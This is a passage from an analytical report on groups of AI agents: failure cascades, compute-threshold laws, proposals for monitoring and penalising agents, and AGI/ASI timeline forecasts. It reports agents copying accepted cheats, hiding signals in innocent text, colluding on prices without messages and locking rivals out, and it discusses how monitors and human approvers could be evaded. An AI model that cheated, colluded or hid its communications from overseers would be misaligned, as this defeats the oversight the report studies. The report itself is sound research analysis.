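x^(−α) × e^(−x/c)

where α was about 2.2 and c is a cut-off set by limits such as how much text an agent can read. Well below the cut-off, cascades of at least 100 events are only about 17 times as rare as cascades of at least 10. If sizes followed a bell curve, cascades far above the average would almost never happen.

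The largest cascade grew with the number of agents to the power 0.85, so doubling the group made it about 1.8 times as large. Larger groups start more cascades, and the largest of many tends to be bigger than the largest of a few, so this growth doesn't require large groups to behave in a new way. Extreme value theory gives an exponent of 1/(α − 1), or about 0.82, close to the 0.85 that Venkatesh and Cui measured. Safety tests with small groups will therefore rarely include cascades as large as the largest ones in a big group.

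Influence also became more concentrated. In large groups, the most active tenth of the participating agents did up to about 34 per cent of the work. All the agents ran on the same model, so the most active ones were not more capable. Agents tended to respond to statements that already had responses, which gave an advantage to agents that attracted attention early. A mistake in one of their statements could affect much of the group's work.

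Larger groups were also worse at combining ideas. In small groups with short cascades, agents combined statements about 21 times for every 100 times they expanded on them, compared with only 7 times in the largest cascades in groups of 512. Of the runs with the most intense activity, 68 per cent failed. Venkatesh and Cui then added a rule that made agents merge existing ideas whenever they had added too many new ones without merging them. Success rates improved by 2 to 12 per cent in relative terms, which supports their explanation.

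The study gives a reason to expect rare, large failures in big groups, but it does not show how dangerous they would be, because it measured coordination on ordinary tasks rather than harm. Its models also included GPT-4o-mini, which is now well out of date.

### Laws that count training operations

Two laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

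Such a threshold fits the first threat argument in one way, because it can be applied without predicting which ability will appear. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will need. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally, which partly covers the period before release.

But compute thresholds work only if ability follows compute closely. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although some may exceed the EU's lower threshold. If efficiency improves at the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, then in about 15 months a training run at the EU's threshold would be enough to produce an ability that now requires a run at California's.

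Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but lower thresholds would cover more and more harmless models from small developers. In the EU, the European Commission can instead designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its test results, its autonomy and its number of users.

Neither threshold counts inference compute, so both treat a company that runs 10,000 copies of a model like one that runs a single copy. Adding inference to the total might not help much. A model uses about two operations per parameter to produce a token. If OpenAI's model used a trillion parameters for each token, an illustrative figure, the 130 billion output tokens of the Navier–Stokes run would have taken about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, plus those needed to read text. The output alone would be about 0.26 per cent of California's threshold. A law aimed at groups of agents would probably work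 better if it considered what the agents can access and what they achieve together in tests.

### Rules and penalties for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards for groups of agents, partly because a patchwork AGI might emerge without anyone noticing. They want agents to work in a controlled market, connected to the internet and the financial system only through monitored channels. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before accepting a risky job, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly became much more frequent.

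These market rules form one of four layers of protection. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring for sudden gains in the group's abilities, and outside regulation, including legal liability and insurance. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four misses one harmful action in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past them all when the failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same actions. Shared failures would be more likely if overseers ran on the same model as the agents they watch.

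Pierucci and colleagues develop the idea of enforcing rules from outside, whatever an agent's goals. Their "governance graph" lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. One program looks for violations in the agents' public actions and messages, and another imposes penalties. If an agent can gain g by breaking a rule and the penalty is S, breaking the rule is not worthwhile when S > g.

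That condition assumes the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only a share q, then q × S must exceed g. If it catches one violation in twenty, for example, the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain. The rules also need to be simple enough to check. A graph with only "active" and "suspended" needs about three settings, but it imposes the same penalty for a small pricing error as for a cartel. Adding a warning stage allows milder responses but takes about nine settings.

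It is also uncertain whether language models weigh penalties in this way. One of Vaid's experiments partly tests this. When the record stated that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that broke the rule by copying the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

The two proposals differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want public rules, so that auditors can inspect them and agents can foresee the consequences of breaking them. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the conditions that trigger an intervention, because they expect capable agents to stay just below any known limit. A system could publish its rules and hide how it detects violations, but outsiders would then find it harder to check that enforcement is fair.

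The compute and time needed for safety checks may be a bigger obstacle. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that these demands could make careful agents lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance. Isolating a market from the world makes it safer but limits the useful work it can do. Requiring human approval for important actions would slow agents down, and a capable group might overwhelm or manipulate the people giving it. Whoever controlled the central enforcement system could also misuse it.

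Many of the proposed measures don't exist yet. They also depend on somebody controlling the environment where agents interact. A company that runs thousands of agents on its own computers would have to impose the rules on itself, and anyone running freely downloadable models could ignore them.

### Whether a group could be easier to oversee

Even so, a group of limited agents might be safer than one very capable model. Tomašev and colleagues point out that overseers can regulate messages and transactions between agents, whereas much of what happens inside a single model is hard to interpret. Overseers can also restrict each agent to the data and tools it needs, so that no agent can carry out a dangerous plan alone.

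Reading the messages is hard because there are so many. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million in 88 hours. At ten seconds a message, about 85 people would have had to read without a break to keep up. Other AI models could do most of the reading, and Anderson recommends using a different model from the one being monitored, ideally from another model family.

Messages may also become less informative. Anderson warns that training agents to communicate within tight token limits could produce messages that people find hard to understand. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which agents hid signals in text that looked innocent. Agents can also coordinate without messages. In Anthropic's simulated market, agents that could no longer communicate directly still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

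Members of a group can also correct one another. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program. In most runs with two older models, one agent locked out the others or the agents reached no settlement, but 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Greater ability alone didn't prevent conflict, because Mythos-class models often shut out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

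Groups of agents don't always use what their members know. In another Anthropic test, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all shared favoured the wrong one. Each agent also had private information, which when combined pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent.

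In Vaid's experiments, warnings also worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests and warning the team before the system accepts any work. Even a rejected cheat can lead other agents to cheat if they can still read it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Deleting rejected work from the record might prevent this, but Vaid has not yet tested it.

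## Forecasts of AGI and ASI that depend on these questions

A forecast of AGI usually extends a trend in ability until it reaches some threshold, so it depends on how steady the trend is and how well the forecaster knows the threshold. A forecast of ASI adds the time needed to get from AGI to AI that outperforms whole organisations. That step could be short if large groups of agents work well together, because a developer could run many copies of the first AGI at once.

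### Effective compute and the date of AGI

Many forecasters measure progress in effective compute, which combines physical computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with a third of the operations, the developer's effective compute triples on the same computers.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade.

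Small errors in the yearly growth rate compound over ten years. Eightfold yearly growth multiplies effective compute by about one billion, and fifteenfold growth by about 580 billion. Ten billion times the effective compute also doesn't mean ten billion times the ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability grows only linearly while compute grows exponentially.

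When ability rises smoothly with effective compute, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend. If an ability instead appears suddenly at some threshold, its date is less certain in both directions. Suppose the best guess is that AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which is three years away if effective compute grows tenfold each year. If the requirement could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 times today's level, AGI could be one to five years away. Tests of the missing ability might not narrow that range, since scores can stay flat until shortly before the threshold.

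The AI Futures Project, a group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, faces this problem in its own model. One milestone in the model is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would take. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

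They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from it, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extrapolate. For example, if the uplift were 1.5 and the remainder doubled every six months, the uplift would reach 5 after 18 months. Companies can observe uplift as it grows, but the forecaster still has to decide how much uplift amounts to full automation.

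### From one AGI to many copies

The computers used to train a model can also run many copies of it. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days with 10²⁶ operations, and the model uses a trillion parameters for each token. The same computers could then generate about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for about 140,000 agents at the average pace of the Navier–Stokes run. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, and agents also have to read, but even a tenth of that capacity would support 14,000 agents. The first AGI could therefore start as thousands of agents working at once.

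If the trends that Genewein and colleagues describe continue, a developer could run ten billion copies of a model in ten years for every copy it can run today. Ten billion is more than the number of people alive. This assumes that the copies stay the same size. Larger models and AI research would both use up some of the growth.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending on hardware stopped growing, the cost of a fixed amount of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes run, worth about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, would cost about $6 after ten years. Large groups of today's agents would therefore become cheap to run even if no better model appeared.

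### How much faster copies make research

Economists often assume research speed grows as N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate work. Ten thousand copies would then work 100 times as fast as one copy if λ is 0.5, but only 16 times as fast if λ is 0.3. If Ord's estimate for small groups of agents, about 0.5 to 0.7, held for groups this large, they would work 100 to 630 times as fast.

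A company that already employs many researchers would gain much less. Suppose 10,000 copies join 1,000 human researchers of equal ability. The workforce grows elevenfold, so research becomes about 3.3 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and about twice as fast if λ is 0.3.

The formula discounts extra workers but not faster ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that ten researchers get less done in a day than one researcher who does everything ten times as fast. To match a tenfold gain in speed, a company would need 100 times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, and more than 2,000 times as many if λ is 0.3. If AGI thinks much faster than people, research could therefore speed up considerably even if its copies coordinate badly.

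### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026, forecasters had little outside evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. The main public evidence is now METR's assessment, which found that Anthropic's capability scores had been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

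METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

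The assessment is weaker evidence about groups of AI agents doing research on their own. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Most of the gain so far seems to come from AI working with people.

Outsiders also cannot verify much of this. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

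Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, but Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looks at an earlier warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the warning threshold by then.

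### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Researchers have to test their ideas for training AI, and each test takes computing power. If an AI company has a million new ideas but only enough computing power for a thousand experiments, more ideas may not help much. This is the main objection to expecting copies of AI systems to hugely accelerate AI research.

Cotra uses a simple Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, and gives labour and experiments equal weight:

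speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Both quantities are multiples of what they would have been without AI's help. A hundredfold increase in labour, with no extra compute, makes progress ten times as fast. The formula assumes that researchers can always partly make up for scarce compute, for instance by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one.

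The harmonic mean of the two quantities is a stricter alternative. With no extra compute for experiments, even unlimited labour could then only double the speed of progress. The table shows what each formula implies for a workforce 10,000 times as large:

| λ | Increase in research labour | Speed of progress, Cobb–Douglas | Speed of progress, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 times | 4 times | 1.9 times |
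| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.7 | 630 times | 25 times | 2.0 times |

If the harmonic mean is more accurate, how well groups of agents work together would matter little, because the agents would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

METR's findings give some reason to prefer the more optimistic formula. At Genewein's rates, hardware and spending together multiply effective compute by 3.75 a year, and algorithms multiply it by another 3. To double the overall pace without any extra hardware, algorithmic progress would have to be about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra estimates the required speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times. Both figures exceed the harmonic mean's limit of 2, so if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, that limit must be too low.

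But this conclusion depends on METR's central estimate. METR got a lower figure of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Algorithmic progress would then need to be only about 1.9 times as fast, which is possible under either formula.

Cotra also estimates how much more research labour the doubling would require. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress has become two to three times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty, and squares this to get four to nine times the labour. The figure today may be nearer ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models. This fits Cotra's estimate, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

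Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so the evidence that would help most to settle the dispute is not public.

If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could become faster than exponential. Suppose the first tenfold gain takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. All the gains together would then take less than two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and expect real limits to slow it long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows where those limits are. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

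### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

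METR's assessment then contradicted the assumption that had lengthened the forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive forecast. This speedup is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

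All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, an AI company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

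METR's assessment was their most important single piece of evidence, but they also tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in AI's help to researchers per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
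| Trend in how much faster staff say they work | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the effect of further automation, which the simple trends leave out. Its date is later if the forecasters also assume that AI was making progress only 1.2 times as fast in May 2026.

The dates are fairly close together, but the five methods are not independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect several at once. Together they therefore supply less evidence than five independent methods would.

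Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. These forecasts don't all refer to the same level of ability, since an AI could beat every individual expert without being ASI.

The record of recent forecasts gives some support to earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

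Overall progress was also slower than the AI Futures Project's scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. However, AI's contribution to research seems to have moved ahead of the scenario.

### The rising cost of agents

A forecast of what AI can do may be a poor guide to what people can afford to use. In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of running an agent on a task at its time horizon by the hours a human would need. If this hourly cost rises with the time horizon, the best agents become less cost-competitive with people even as they become more capable.

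Ord read the costs from a METR chart. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, but their hourly cost rose steeply on tasks near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full time horizon. It succeeded only half the time at that length, so a user who could recognise failures and try again would pay about $700 for each successful hour of work.

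This is moderate evidence at best, as Ord says. The chart covered only a few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high. The price of reaching a fixed test score has also dropped five- to thirteenfold a year, according to estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues. At the slowest of those rates, $350 would become $70 after one year, well below the human price. High costs would then delay widespread use of a new ability by about a year rather than prevent it, but the delay would grow if each new ability started out further above the human price.

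Groups of agents make the problem worse, because they finish sooner only by using more tokens in total. An AI company might pay more to speed up its own research, but most businesses would probably prefer to wait.

Ord's argument also implies that the trend may slow, because spending on inference can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, describes a scenario in which time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months. After that, they would stay about ten times as long as on the old trend but grow at the old rate. The faster growth in Anthropic's capability scores during 2026 suggests that such a slowdown has not yet begun at Anthropic.

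### Slow organisations and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI could transform society, and call for more evidence on whether AI will come to improve itself. But they expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its abilities improve.

This is a strong argument about AI's effects on society, because a hospital that buys a much better AI still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The argument is weaker evidence about when AGI will exist, because an AI company can use a new model internally long before hospitals do. AGI could therefore arrive early and still change society slowly.

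The difference between well-specified and open-ended tasks matters more directly for the date. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well it applies to broader abilities. Much of AI research gives clear results, such as a lower loss, but choosing a good research direction is more open-ended. If AI stays much weaker at open-ended work, it could speed up parts of AI research for years and still lack the breadth that AGI requires.

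### Which forecasts would move

Better evidence about groups of agents would affect some of these forecasts much more than others:

| Forecast | If large groups prove weak | If large groups prove strong |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, from simple trends | Little change | Somewhat earlier |
| Superhuman AI researcher, from the full model | Somewhat later | Somewhat earlier |
| AI better than top experts before 2028 | Less likely | More likely |
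| Time from AGI to ASI | Longer | Much shorter |
| Broad changes in society | Little change | Possibly earlier |

Forecasts based on simple trends would change least because those trends come from measured progress, which already includes any gains Anthropic gets from running agents in groups. Society could change earlier if groups of agents could replace whole organisations, since change would not have to wait for existing organisations to adapt.

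The answers to these questions would change forecasts of the time from AGI to ASI the most. If thousands of AGI copies could work together as well as the best human organisations, and faster, they might meet the standard for ASI almost immediately. Otherwise, ASI would not arrive until models improved.

Copies could still shorten that wait by doing research. Suppose ASI needs algorithms 100 times as efficient as those behind the first AGI. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, getting there would take about 4.2 years. With a workforce 10,000 times as large and the Cobb–Douglas formula, it would take about five months if λ is 0.5 and about a year if λ is 0.3. With the harmonic mean, it would take a little over two years for either value of λ. All these times would be longer if good ideas became harder to find.
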